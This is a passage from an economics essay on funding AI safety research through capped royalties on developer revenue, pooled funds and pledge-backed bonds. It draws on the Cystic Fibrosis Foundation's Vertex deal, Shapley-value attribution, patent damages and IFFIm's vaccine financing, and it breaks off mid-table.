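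The 4.25 figure comes from a small sample. About 22 of the 67 deals involved drugs in trials, and only half of those had a cap. In the other half, investors took the risk of failure in return for a share of sales with no upper limit. Gibson Dunn, which counted a somewhat different set of deals, found a median cap of 1.9 times for synthetic royalties, with a range of 1.43 to 4 times.

Investors seem to be avoiding unfinished research. Covington & Burling report that no deal in 2025 funded a drug before the end of its Phase III trials, the large trials that usually precede approval. In at least one partial exception, Royalty Pharma paid $250 million for a royalty on a Revolution Medicines cancer drug before the first Phase III results, expecting an annual return "in the teens". But even that drug had very good results from earlier trials. Basic research on AI safety is at a much earlier stage,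 and in drug development, universities, governments or charities have usually paid for work of that kind.

### The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation

Cystic fibrosis is a fatal genetic disease that mainly damages the lungs and digestive system. In 1989, scientists supported by the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation discovered the faulty gene, but drug companies showed little interest in a disease with so few patients. The foundation's president, Robert Beall, began calling companies, hoping to pay one to look for a drug. Only two called back, according to the foundation's *Our Venture Philanthropy Model*.

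Aurora Biosciences, one of the foundation's partners, used robots to test thousands of compounds a day. The foundation paid it for a feasibility study in 1998 and committed $40 million in 2000, although nobody knew whether any compound could correct the defect. Vertex Pharmaceuticals bought Aurora in 2001 and continued the work. The foundation added $21 million in 2004 and later another $22 million for research through 2008, as BioWorld reported. In all, the foundation gave Vertex's programme about $150 million, according to Chemistry World's *‘Venture philanthropy’ model pays off with massive cash injection for charity*.

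In return, Vertex promised a royalty on any drugs that resulted. Vertex Pharmaceuticals' *Form 10-Q/A* (2011) includes the contract that the two sides signed in May 2004.

| Subject | What they agreed |
|---|---|
| Drugs covered | Those based on compounds that Vertex or Aurora made or tested in the funded programme |
| Royalty | A percentage of annual net sales, starting at 4% (the published copy hides the higher rates) |
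| Checking | Vertex reports sales every quarter, and the foundation may send in an independent accountant once a year |
| Decisions | A joint committee oversees the research, but Vertex has the final say on most questions |
| If Vertex stops work | After a gap of more than 180 days, the foundation can claim an exclusive licence to develop the compounds itself |
| Publication | Either side may publish, once the other has had time to comment and file patents |
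| Selling the royalty | The foundation must first negotiate with Vertex for 60 days |

A royalty on sales is worthless if the company drops the drug for something more profitable. The clause about stopping work dealt with this risk. Under the licence, if Vertex abandoned the programme, it could not keep the compounds from everyone else.

Vertex chose its first candidate, VX-770, in 2005. American regulators approved it in 2012 as Kalydeco, the first drug to treat the underlying cause of cystic fibrosis. Vertex later disclosed that the royalty rates on Kalydeco and its early successors ranged from single digits to "sub-teens".

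In November 2014 the foundation sold its royalties to Royalty Pharma for $3.3 billion, then the largest purchase of its kind. Royalty Pharma borrowed $2.7 billion of this from a bank (Royalty Pharma, 2014). The foundation kept a half share of the royalties on any annual sales above $5.8 billion. It sold this share in November 2020 for $575 million and a possible further $75 million (Royalty Pharma, 2020). The foundation therefore received at least $3.875 billion, about 26 times what it had given to Vertex's programme.

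The multiple is lower once the foundation's other investments are included. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Cystic Fibrosis Foundation* puts the foundation's total investment in drug companies at $450 million, which means the two sales brought in 8.6 times the money invested. That is still an extraordinary result for a charity, and WHYY's *With big money comes big questions for Cystic Fibrosis Foundation* describes the payout's size as probably unique. Other charities that copy the model are likely to earn far less. The payout also depended on a very high price for the drug, which created a conflict of interest for a charity whose supporters had to pay it.

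Royalty Pharma did well too. It now collects about $250 million a quarter from Vertex's cystic fibrosis drugs, enough to cover both purchases in roughly four years. But when it made the first purchase, Kalydeco was the only one of these drugs on the market. Trikafta, by far the biggest seller today, arrived in 2019. By selling early, the foundation gave up some of the later revenue but no longer bore the risk that it wouldn't materialise. Beall told Chemistry World that people with the disease "can't wait" for help. The foundation now invests more than $225 million a year in research and care.

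### Why the contract worked

The foundation and Vertex agreed on a royalty before either knew whether there would be a drug. Vertex needed money for a risky programme, and promising a share of sales that might never happen was a cheap way to raise it. If the foundation had waited until the drug was approved to ask for a royalty, Vertex would have had no reason to agree, because the foundation would already have spent its money. This is a hold-up problem, which vaccine suppliers also face.

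Having one main funder and one company also helped, because nobody had to divide the credit among dozens of laboratories. The contract covered specific compounds, which Vertex sold as named drugs with published sales figures.

Even so, the two parties to the royalty now disagree over what it covers. Many of Vertex's drugs are combinations, and the amended contract splits their sales equally among the active ingredients. Trikafta has three ingredients, two with the higher rates and one with a rate of 4 percent, so its overall royalty is slightly over 9 percent.

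Vertex's newer drug, Alyftrek, contains a version of one of Trikafta's ingredients with some of the hydrogen replaced by a heavier form. Royalty Pharma considers it the same ingredient and expects a royalty of about 8 percent of sales, but Vertex has paid about 4 percent. On Alyftrek's sales of $380 million in the last quarter of 2025, the difference is about $15 million. MarketBeat (2026) reports that arbitrators should settle the dispute around the middle of 2027. The dispute concerns an identifiable molecule, and no one could point to anything comparable when tracing an AI developer's revenue to a piece of safety research.

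### Public grants repaid from sales

Some governments give grants that companies repay only if the research produces something they can sell. The Israel Innovation Authority collects 3 to 5 percent of a company's annual revenue from the funded project until the company has repaid the grant with interest. A company that received $1 million and then sold $5 million of the product each year would owe $150,000 to $250,000 a year and, ignoring interest, would repay the grant in four to seven years.

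These grants come with conditions that serve the public funder's aims. Companies must do the core research in Israel and need permission to transfer the technology abroad. If they move production abroad, the cap on their repayments can rise to 300 percent of the grant plus interest, according to the law firm Goldfarb. A safety funder could similarly raise the cap on a developer's royalty, for example from 2 to 3 times, if the developer stopped giving independent researchers access to its models.

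The BIRD Foundation, which supports joint projects by Israeli and American companies, takes 5 percent of gross sales with no time limit. A company that repays within a year owes 100 percent of the award, and this rises to 150 percent from the fifth year. BIRD (2025) defines the product by what it does, so a company can't escape the royalty by rebuilding the same product with different technology. A definition like this might have prevented the dispute over Alyftrek. Small companies can choose to pay 7 percent of the growth in their total revenue instead, which avoids having to decide which sales came from the project.

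Neither scheme is likely to pay for itself. Ignoring interest, BIRD would break even only if two-thirds of its money went to projects that eventually repaid 150 percent. The Israeli authority normally collects only the grant and interest from its successes, so its successes don't cover its failures. Repayment lets a public funder reuse part of its budget, but the amount repaid does not show whether the grants led to research that companies would not have done anyway. For example, a company with an almost finished product is likely to repay but may have needed the grant least.

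### A royalty on an AI developer's revenue

There is no royalty on AI revenue to sell yet, so the first deal would have to create one. Suppose a financier advances $100 million to an independent safety institute. A developer agrees to pay the financier 0.02 percent of its total revenue until the payments reach $200 million, which caps the return at twice the advance. The developer's annual revenue starts at $50 billion, between OpenAI's forecast for 2026 and Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. It then grows by 30 percent a year.

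The total paid after n years, in millions of dollars, is:

total = 10 × (1.3^n − 1) / 0.3 (up to a maximum of 200)

| Year | Developer's revenue | Royalty payment | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50.0 billion | $10.0 million | $10.0 million |
| 2 | $65.0 billion | $13.0 million | $23.0 million |
| 3 | $84.5 billion | $16.9 million | $39.9 million |
| 4 | $109.9 billion | $22.0 million | $61.9 million |
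| 5 | $142.8 billion | $28.6 million | $90.4 million |
| 6 | $185.6 billion | $37.1 million | $127.6 million |
| 7 | $241.3 billion | $48.3 million | $175.8 million |
| 8 | $313.7 billion | $24.2 million | $200.0 million |

The financier recovers its $100 million during the sixth year and reaches the cap in the eighth. If each payment arrives at the end of the year, the financier earns 14.6 percent a year, similar to the return Royalty Pharma expected from Revolution Medicines.

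The next table shows when the payments would reach the cap, and the financier's annual return, for other rates of royalty and growth.

| Growth in revenue | Royalty of 0.01% | Royalty of 0.02% | Royalty of 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | Year 17 (6.9%) | Year 12 (10.8%) | Year 7 (21.3%) |
| 30% a year | Year 10 (10.5%) | Year 8 (14.6%) | Year 5 (24.9%) |
| 50% a year | Year 8 (12.9%) | Year 6 (17.3%) | Year 4 (27.8%) |

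The developer pays a total of $200 million in every case, so a higher royalty rate only makes it pay sooner. At the lowest rate, the financier depends heavily on revenue many years away. A sharp fall in revenue would be worse for the financier than slow growth. If the developer's revenue grew as planned for three years, then halved and stayed there, a royalty of 0.02 percent would not reach the $200 million cap until year 22.

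A royalty would be an expensive way for a developer with plenty of cash to fund research. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the eight payments in the main example are worth $155 million today, while the institute receives $100 million. Anthropic could instead give the institute $100 million outright. A royalty makes more sense for a developer that is short of cash, as OpenAI is, or one that will commit money only if its sales hold up.

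A philanthropic financier could make the royalty much cheaper for the developer by accepting a lower return. If it wanted only its $100 million back with 5 percent annual interest, as in the Israeli scheme, the same 0.02 percent of revenue would repay it during the sixth year. The developer would pay $122 million in total, and the financier could then lend the money to another institute.

The financier could also sell the royalty, as the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation did. After three years, the financier would have received $39.9 million and would still be owed $160.1 million. A buyer who expected the forecast to hold and wanted a 10 percent annual return would pay about $119 million for the remaining payments.

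So far, the developer pays whether or not the institute finds anything useful. The contract could instead require payment only if the research passed an agreed test. If the research had a 50 percent chance of passing, the royalty rate would have to double to 0.04 percent and the cap to 4 times for the financier to receive the same average payment each year. Doubling only the cap would reduce the financier's return, calculated on average payments, to 10.5 percent, because the extra money would come later. A cap of 4 times is close to the median for drugs in trials.

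### What does not carry over from drugs

Vertex could publish its findings and still stop competitors from selling its compounds, because it held patents on them. Safety researchers usually publish their methods without patenting them, so developers don't need a licence and have no reason to pay a royalty. An institute could keep its results secret and charge for access, but people using models from developers that didn't pay would lose the protection.

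The money for developing cystic fibrosis drugs also went to the company that later paid the royalty, whereas in the AI example the money goes to the institute. The developer takes on an obligation of up to $200 million and receives research that its competitors can also read.

A financier could copy the original arrangement by advancing the $100 million to the developer on condition that it spend the money on safety research. But a developer that already planned to spend $100 million on safety research could use the advance to replace its own money, and total research would not increase. To prevent this, the contract would have to require safety spending above an agreed baseline, and outsiders would struggle to check that spending while developers keep their safety budgets private.

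A developer would therefore need another reason to sign. It might want a say in which problems the institute studies, or early warning of weaknesses in its own models. A large customer or an insurer might require it to sign, or its main competitors might agree to pay the same percentage. In the example, a modest benefit could justify the cost, since $10 million is only 0.02 percent of $50 billion. Such a benefit would be less likely to justify a royalty of 1 percent.

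Drugs also stay on sale much longer than AI models. Royalty Pharma expects its royalties to last about 13 years on average, while a developer may replace a model within months. A royalty on one named model could end before the financier had recovered much, so the example uses the developer's total revenue. A royalty on total revenue is simpler to audit and prevents a dispute like the one over Alyftrek. However, it does not tie the payment to the success of the research, as a drug royalty does.

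Investors in drug royalties can also spread their risk more easily. Royalty Pharma holds royalties on more than 35 drugs, and none provided more than 26 percent of its receipts in 2025. A financier of AI safety research would have only a few large developers to choose from, and a fall in the price of AI services could reduce all their revenues at once.

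## Working out how much revenue a piece of research produced

For a royalty to pay more for research that helped the business more, the developer and the funder need to decide how much of a product's revenue is due to a particular piece of research, which is called attribution. Vertex and Royalty Pharma disagree about this even for a medicine with a handful of known ingredients. An AI model combines the work of thousands of people, many of whom never worked for the company that sells it.

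### Lost revenue and shared credit

Attribution mixes two questions: how much the developer would have earned without the research, and how to divide revenue that several contributions produced together.

Suppose a developer's capability research, which makes its models more capable, would earn $40 billion a year by itself. Its safety research alone would earn nothing, because there would be no model to sell. Together they earn $60 billion, because customers pay more for a model they can trust. Without the safety research the developer would lose $20 billion, and without the capability research it would lose all $60 billion. If it promised each group of researchers the revenue it would lose without its work, it would owe $80 billion, which is $20 billion more than it earned.

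The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, always divides exactly the total. It imagines the contributions arriving one at a time, credits each with the revenue it adds on arrival, and averages the result over every possible order. In billions of dollars:

safety = ½ × (60 − 40) + ½ × 0 = 10

capability = ½ × 40 + ½ × (60 − 0) = 50

If a second safety method does the same job equally well, having both earns no more than having one. Each method then adds $20 billion only if it arrives after the capability research and before the other method, which happens in one of the six possible orders.

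| Contribution | Revenue lost without it | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| One safety method: capability research | $60 billion | $50 billion |
| One safety method: the method | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| Two safety methods: capability research | $60 billion | $53.3 billion |
| Two safety methods: each method | Nothing | $3.3 billion |

*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) uses the invention of calculus as a real example. Newton and Leibniz would each have invented it without the other. If credit is measured by what the world would have lost without each man, neither deserves any, while the Shapley value gives each of them half.

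Sempere also argues that rewarding people for what would be lost without them leads to poor choices. Two donors with $1,000 each can jointly fund a project that produces 15 units of benefit, or fund separate projects that produce 10 units each. The joint project needs both donors, so each can claim all 15 units and will prefer it, even though separate projects would produce 20 in total. Under the Shapley value, each donor gets credit for 7.5 units from the joint project or 10 from a separate one.

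The Shapley value has its own weaknesses as a basis for payment. A laboratory's credit can fall from $10 billion to $3.3 billion if someone else publishes an equally good method, even though the laboratory's method is just as useful as before. The credit also depends on who counts as a single contributor. If the capability research consisted of four teams, all of them essential, the safety method's credit would drop from $10 billion to $4 billion. Conversely, a safety institute could raise its credit from $10 billion to a combined $13.3 billion by splitting into two companies whose work was useless apart.

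Both methods also depend on revenue that nobody has observed, because the developer has sales figures only for the combination of contributions it sold. Three contributions can form eight combinations, and 20 can form more than a million.

### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known case of safety research that became commercially valuable. People choose the better of two outputs from a system. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the system to produce outputs that this model scores highly.

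Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that AI agents could learn from human feedback with far less human effort than earlier systems needed. They taught agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots, using feedback on less than 1 percent of what the agents did. About an hour of a person's time was enough to teach some new behaviours.

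Of the six authors, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg worked at DeepMind. Tom Brown listed no employer. Amodei and Brown later co-founded Anthropic, so the paper is linked to all three of today's best-known developers.

Christiano saw the method as a basic step towards harder work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving started a larger team at OpenAI to apply the method to language models, and the team finished its first project in 2019. Others then adapted the method for OpenAI's products. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, give human feedback as an example of a technique that began as safety research and also made AI systems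 more helpful to users.

It is much harder to say how much of ChatGPT's success was due to the method. Christiano argued in early 2023 that the method had little effect on developers' revenue at the time. In his view, OpenAI could have got a similar result by training the model to imitate good conversations. He gave more weight to the easy chat interface, free access and improvements in the underlying model since GPT-3. He also thought that somebody would eventually have developed training with human feedback.

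A critic who debated this with him attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to human feedback. The critic later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved aggressively towards users in early 2023. An outside commentator guessed that Microsoft had trained it without reinforcement learning from human feedback. If so, the next-best method had produced a much less marketable product. Another participant replied that Microsoft had probably just used the next-best method badly.

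People have disagreed about how training on human feedback affected AI progress and investment, and a royalty based on attribution would raise the same dispute. Suppose a chatbot has sales of $1 billion and a funder is due 5 percent of the revenue that human feedback produced. If human feedback accounts for half of the sales, the funder gets $25 million. If imitation would have worked almost as well, the funder gets close to nothing. Two well-informed people could not settle which is right, even if they could examine the product.

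If a donor had paid for OpenAI's part of the 2017 research in return for a fixed percentage of sales of any OpenAI product trained with the method, the donor could have used published papers to show where the method came from and that OpenAI had adopted it. An auditor could have checked the sales. The donor would not have needed to prove how much of the revenue the method produced.

However, the donor could not have claimed anything from Google or Anthropic under a contract that only OpenAI had signed. It might also have lost its claim on later OpenAI models. Developers have since replaced some of the human judges with AI systems that rate outputs against written principles. A contract that covered only human feedback might not apply to a model trained this way, and the two sides could have a dispute like the one over Alyftrek.

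A contract based on attribution would have been even harder to apply, because it would have to separate the 2017 paper's contribution from that of everything that built on it. Delaney and colleagues counted 31 papers on improving human feedback that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. Some of those papers are alternatives to one another, and others are useful only in combination, so the credit for each would depend on how the contract treated the rest.

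### Harms that never happen

Human feedback at least changed a product that people buy. Other safety research is valuable because it prevents accidents, and no one can tell from sales figures that an accident was prevented.

A monitoring method might cut the annual chance of an accident that would end all of a developer's sales from 2 percent to 1 percent. If the developer's annual revenue is $60 billion, the method is worth $600 million a year on average. But in 99 years out of 100, sales would be the same with or without it. In the other year, the method would prevent the accident, and probably nobody would know that it had. The $600 million also excludes any harm the accident would do to outsiders.

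Estimating the value from the change in risk would not require sales data, but people would have to agree on the two probabilities. If one expert thought that the method reduced the risk by 1 percentage point and another thought 0.01 points, their valuations would be $600 million and $6 million. Insurers can use past accidents to price common risks, but these are little help in estimating the risk of a catastrophe that has never occurred.

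Some valuable research reduces revenue. If an institute discovers that a new model is dangerous and the developer delays its release, the finding lowers that year's sales. A contract based on revenue would pay the institute nothing for the finding, even though it may be the year's most useful result.

### How courts value one feature of a product

American courts often have to decide how much of a product's value comes from one invention. When a company infringes a patent, the law entitles the owner to at least a reasonable royalty. If the product has other valuable features, the owner has to separate their value from the patented feature's, which lawyers call apportionment. The jury estimates the royalty the two sides would have agreed on if they had negotiated when the infringement began.

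*Willis Electric Co., Ltd. v. Polygroup Ltd* (2026) concerned artificial Christmas trees with built-in lights. Willis had patented a connector that joins two sections of the trunk and their wiring in one step. Its expert proposed a royalty of $5 a tree. The expert for its rival, Polygroup, proposed 25 to 35 cents, or roughly $2.7 million to $3.7 million in total. The jury chose $4, or about $42.5 million in total, and the Federal Circuit upheld the award on appeal.

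Willis's expert had unusually good evidence. Merrill and Schwerin explain in *Federal Circuit Affirms $42 Million Damages Award* that Willis earned $24 on a tree with the one-step connection and $4 on a tree without it. The difference was $20 for Willis's trees and $4.30 for Polygroup's. The expert also examined five licences, which suggested a royalty of $2 to $5, and surveys in which customers were willing to pay more for the feature.

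Even with this evidence, the companies disagreed about what they were valuing. Polygroup wanted to count only the connectors, while Willis included the convenience of joining the trunk and the wiring in one step. The Federal Circuit left that question to the jury. It described a reasonable royalty as "an informed estimate" and accepted that competent experts could reach different figures from the same facts.

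Other patent owners have lost their awards because they could not support their estimates. In May 2025 the same court overturned a $20 million verdict against Google because the trial judge should not have admitted the expert's evidence on the royalty rate, according to Fish & Richardson's *En Banc Federal Circuit Grants Google a New Trial in EcoFactor Case*. Crouch (2026) lists a $64 million award against the tyre maker Goodyear that failed because of inadequate apportionment.

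An AI developer rarely sells the same model with and without a safety method, but it could give some customers a version without the method and compare what the two groups spent. This might work for a method that reduces rude or unhelpful answers, but it would be reckless for one that prevents dangerous behaviour. The comparison would also miss any sales that came from the developer's general reputation for safety. When courts estimate what an invention is worth, they have a patent that describes it in detail, but most safety methods have no patent.

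### Tracing medicines to public research

Several studies have tried to connect new medicines to research funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. They link a grant to a scientific paper, the paper to a patent that cites it, and the patent to a drug.

Pierre Azoulay, Matthew Clancy, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat used this trail in 2025 to estimate what might have been lost if the NIH's budget had been 40 percent smaller. As Clancy explains in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*, they used reviewers' scores to identify the bottom 40 percent of grants awarded between 1980 and 2007, then looked for links between these "at-risk" grants and drugs approved this century. The numbers below cover 557 drugs approved between 2000 and 2023 and come from MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines*.

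| Link between the drug and the NIH | Share of drugs |
|---|---|
| A patent cites at least one NIH-funded publication | 59.4% |
| A patent cites at least one publication from an at-risk grant | 51.4% |
| At least a quarter of the cited research is from at-risk grants | 11.7% |
| A direct link to an NIH project that produced new findings for the drug | 7.1% |
| A direct link to an at-risk project | About 2.5% |

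The at-risk grants contributed to half of the drugs by one test and to one in 40 by another. Azoulay and his co-authors warn that a citation does not prove a drug needed the research. An inventor may cite a paper as background, or to explain how the invention differs from it. The count can also be too low, because it leaves out research that influenced a drug through several later papers.

Using a broader definition of a link, *Contribution of NIH funding to new drug approvals 2010–2016* (Cleary, Beierlein and colleagues, 2018) connected NIH-funded research to all 210 drugs approved in that period. The funding came to more than $100 billion, over 90 percent of it for basic research on the parts of the body that the drugs act on. Because every drug has such a link, this measure can show that public research matters, but it doesn't help decide which drug company owes more.

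Adding up costs instead of citations also produces a wide range of estimates. *Comparison of Research Spending on New Drug Approvals* (2023) puts the NIH's average cost at $1.44 billion for each drug approved from 2010 to 2019, including spending on failed candidates. The figure rises to $2.96 billion if it includes the 10.5 percent annual return that a drug company's investors might expect. It falls to $711 million with a 3 percent discount rate and the cost of basic research divided among all the drugs that benefited from it.

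The choice of what to count can change whether the NIH or the drug industry appears to have paid more. With comparable accounting for basic research, failures and the cost of capital, the NIH invested at least as much as the industry. But on clinical trials alone, the NIH spent $8.1 billion, about a tenth of what the industry reported, according to Harvard Catalyst's *NIH Spent $8.1B for Phased Clinical Trials of Drugs Approved 2010-19*. In a royalty negotiation, a public funder would prefer the first comparison and a drug company would prefer the second.

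Measuring the effect of a whole programme is more reliable than tracing individual papers. A review by Sampat, in *Taking Stock*, describes a study of cases where the NIH's funding process gave some research areas more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise. An extra $10 million led to 2.3 additional private-sector patents, about half of them for diseases other than the one the money was meant for.

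This method accounts directly for what would have happened without the funding, but it needs many research areas and a source of near-random variation between them. AI safety has only a few large developers, and they all read the same papers. Even if a similar study were possible, it would estimate the average return on safety funding, not how much a developer should pay a particular institute.

### Measuring what training data adds

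Computer scientists face a similar problem when they try to value the data used to train an AI model. They can remove some of the data, retrain the model and measure the difference, which someone valuing research cannot do.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, propose using the Shapley value to share revenue with copyright owners. They train a model on every combination of the owners' data and measure how likely each version is to produce the picture the customer received. An owner whose data makes the picture much more likely gets a larger share of the payment.

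Wang and colleagues tested this on paintings by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt, which form 16 combinations. When the model imitated one painter, that painter's work usually received the largest share. When a picture drew on none of the four, the shares were almost equal. The researchers consider this sensible, but if a fixed royalty were divided this way, each painter's estate would receive about a quarter of it for a picture that didn't draw on the painter's work, unless the developer kept the money.

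The cost of the calculation rises quickly with the number of contributors. *Local Shapley* (2026) identifies retraining as the main expense. Ten safety methods would form 1,024 combinations, so if each version of the model cost $10 million to train, the full calculation would cost more than $10 billion. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) describes a common shortcut, which is to add data in randomly sampled orders and stop once the improvements become negligible. Wang and colleagues expect their scheme to work best with a handful of owners who each supply a lot of data.

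Small contributions are also hard to measure consistently. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and found that just swapping the order of two training images greatly changed the estimated influence of one of them. Their method gives steadier scores in a single training run, and they used it on a language model with 8 billion parameters to find data that someone had planted to change its opinions.

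The value assigned to training data also depends on the test used to judge the model. *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (Shen, Yang and Liu, 2026) found that adding noise to the test data shrank the values of the training examples towards zero. A developer that chose the test could therefore reduce what it owed without changing the model.

Wang and colleagues think randomness matters much less for large collections of data than for single examples. A major safety method might likewise have a measurable effect on a model's behaviour. But these techniques only measure changes in a model's output, so calculating revenue would still require estimating how customers would have responded to those changes.

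### Contracts that avoid attribution

None of these methods is reliable enough to determine the size of a large payment between parties with opposing interests. A developer and a funder can avoid the problem by agreeing to base payment on something else.

The simplest approach is for the two sides to agree on a royalty rate in advance, as Vertex and the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation did. They then need only a sales figure to calculate the payment. They negotiate the rate before anyone knows what the research is worth, whereas patent courts have to imagine a negotiation afterwards. The drawback is that the developer would owe no more for a method that earned it $10 billion than for one it never used, unless the contract also included a test of whether the method was used.

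Fixed royalties can also add up. One royalty of 0.02 percent is a minor cost, but a developer that signed 100 such contracts would owe 2 percent of its revenue. An overall limit would protect the developer, but the contracts would then need a rule for who gets less when the limit applies, which brings back the problem of dividing the credit.

Under a pooled fund, developers would pay in a fixed share of their revenue, and a panel of experts would decide which research deserved the money. At 0.1 percent, a developer with annual revenue of $60 billion would pay $60 million a year. The panel could reward a method that prevented accidents or a finding that delayed a dangerous product, even if neither had increased sales. It would need to judge only which results were more useful than others, without putting a dollar value on each.

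The pool therefore replaces measurement with judgement. Sampat's review offers some evidence on how well experts judge research. NIH reviewers' scores help predict publications, heavily cited papers and patents, even after allowing for the applicants' prestige. They are less useful for separating applications of similar quality near the funding cut-off. Reviewers favour applicants whose work is close to their own, but they also know more about that work, and one study found this knowledge made up for the bias. Risky projects do worse when researchers, especially new ones, apply to renew their grants.

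Those reviewers were judging proposals, but a panel judging finished work would have more evidence, particularly if it waited a few years to see which methods developers adopted. It would also face more pressure, because developers might favour research that helped their products, and laboratories would lobby for larger shares. The panel would need members with no stake in the developers or the laboratories.

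Financiers would find a claim on the pool harder to value than a fixed royalty. An institute with 10 percent of a $60 million pool would get $6 million. If the pool grew to $80 million but the institute's share fell to 5 percent, it would get $4 million. The panel could reduce this uncertainty by awarding each share for five years at a time, so that financiers would need to forecast only the developers' revenue. But the panel would then be slower to move money to better research.

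A third arrangement, payment by use, suits tools and services. In the hypothetical case where five developers agreed to buy an audit tool for $250,000 an audit, the supplier can count the audits, so no one has to estimate how much revenue the tool produced. A published idea is much harder to charge for, because developers can copy it. The most basic research, which many later tools rely on, would usually earn nothing.

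Charging for each use also discourages use. If an extra audit costs the supplier $50,000 and is worth $100,000 to the developer, it should go ahead, but the developer will skip it if the price is $250,000. The loss is greater if the audit would also have protected the public. A flat annual fee for unlimited audits would remove this disincentive, but the developer would then pay the same amount however many audits it ran.

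## Raising the money before the payment arrives

A laboratory that spends $6 million a year and has $3 million in the bank will run out of money in six months, even if a developer has promised it $40 million in five years. Somebody else has to fund it until then, and will want to know what happens if the $40 million never comes.

### Bonds backed by pledges

Frontloading means borrowing against pledges that fall due over many years to spend the money now. The International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm) has done this since 2006 for Gavi, the alliance that ran the pneumococcal programme. According to IFFIm (2026), 11 governments have pledged about $9.7 billion, payable through 2037, and its bonds have raised $11.3 billion.

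A government first signs a grant agreement with Gavi that fixes its payments, often for 20 years or more. Lawyers confirm in writing that the agreement binds the government. Gavi transfers its right to the payments to IFFIm. IFFIm sells bonds to investors, passes the cash to Gavi, and repays the investors as the governments pay. The first bond, which ran for five years and paid 5 percent interest, raised $1 billion in 2006. It gave Gavi almost seven years' worth of pledges at once, according to IFFIm's guide for donors (2024).

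IFFIm has raised more than the governments pledged because it has to sell new bonds to repay old ones while it waits for the governments to pay. Its bonds last only three to five years on average. By the end of 2023 it had taken in $8.7 billion from bonds and $4.7 billion from governments. It had repaid $6.7 billion to bondholders and given $5.8 billion to Gavi.

IFFIm therefore depends on finding buyers for its next bond, so it keeps enough cash to cover the next 12 months of interest and repayments without selling one. It also limits its debt, after subtracting cash, to a share of the present value of the unpaid pledges. In June 2024 the limit was 73.4 percent. It doesn't borrow against the rest, partly because governments may pay less if the countries that Gavi helps fall far behind on their debts to the International Monetary Fund.

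A cushion protects lenders but reduces the money available today. The table shows what a promise of $100 million a year for ten years might raise.

| Who promises | Interest rate | Present value | Share that lenders advance | Cash today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A group of governments | 5% | $772 million | 73.4% | $567 million |
| A young AI developer | 8.5% | $656 million | 50% | $328 million |

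The 8.5 percent is the rate investors charged on the riskiest part of a loan for Anthropic's chips, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). The 50 percent is an assumption.

Governments borrow cheaply because they can raise taxes and most have repaid their debts for decades. IFFIm also has 11 government donors, so it would keep most of its income if a small one defaulted. By the end of 2023, its average borrowing cost was only 0.07 percentage points higher than its donors', or $700,000 a year on $1 billion. A young AI developer has only a few years of sales. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while its bills for computing power are fixed. If sales fell, a research pledge would compete with those bills for money.

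Critics argue that even IFFIm's version costs too much. They traced its payments from 2006 to 2019 and counted $879 million in interest to bondholders and $57 million in fees to banks, lawyers and other firms. Together these came to 30 percent of what governments had paid in by then. IFFIm's own accounts, however, show only $303 million in interest by the end of 2023.

The gap probably comes from swaps, contracts that exchange payments in one currency for payments in another. IFFIm sold many early bonds in currencies with high interest rates, such as the South African rand, and used swaps to turn those payments into dollars at a lower rate. The critics' total may therefore overstate the cost in dollars. But the critics also found that IFFIm owed about $500 million on its swaps in 2019, so IFFIm's own interest figure may leave out part of the cost.

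Critics also object that governments could have borrowed the money themselves, at slightly lower interest and with fewer fees, and given it to Gavi immediately. This objection is harder to answer. IFFIm is attractive partly because a pledge does not add to a government's official debt under EU accounting rules. A developer with plenty of cash could likewise pay the laboratory directly.

Frontloading is also useful only if someone can spend the money well straight away. IFFIm's founders chose vaccines because immunisation programmes could expand quickly. AI safety research may expand more slowly. By one 2026 estimate, between 30 and 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team, which handled more than $140 million in 2025, had three grant investigators late that year. If a bond raised $567 million at 5 percent interest and half the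 money went unspent for a year, borrowing that half would cost about $14 million in interest, minus whatever the cash earned.

### Pooling risky projects

Bond buyers want predictable payments, which a single research project can't provide. In 2012 Jose-Maria Fernandez, Roger Stein and Andrew Lo proposed a solution for drug development. In their example, a drug costs $200 million to develop and has a 5 percent chance of success. Anyone who lent money for one such drug would probably lose it. But a $30 billion fund could back 150 of them, and if they succeeded or failed independently, the chance of at least one success would be:

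1 − 0.95^150 = 99.95 percent

The chance of at least two successes would be 99.6 percent. The fund could therefore sell bonds to cautious investors, such as pension funds, and repay them from the first successes. Investors willing to take more risk would buy shares in the fund and receive whatever was left.

A fund for AI safety could be much smaller. Suppose 150 projects cost $1 million each, and each has a 5 percent chance of producing a result for which a group of developers has promised $40 million. On average, the fund would earn $300 million on the $150 million it spent. If it promised its lenders the first $80 million, two successes would repay them. At 6 percent interest over five years, the fund could borrow about $60 million against that promise. Donors or investors willing to take more risk would have to supply the other $90 million.

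These figures assume that the projects are independent and the developers pay. The next table relaxes each assumption.

| Situation | Chance of repaying lenders in full |
|---|---|
| 150 independent projects, and the developers always pay | 99.6% |
| 150 independent projects, with a 20% chance that all the developers stop paying | 79.7% |
| 1,500 independent projects, with the same 20% chance | 80.0% |
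| 150 projects that depend on one idea, which has a 50% chance of being right | 50.0% |

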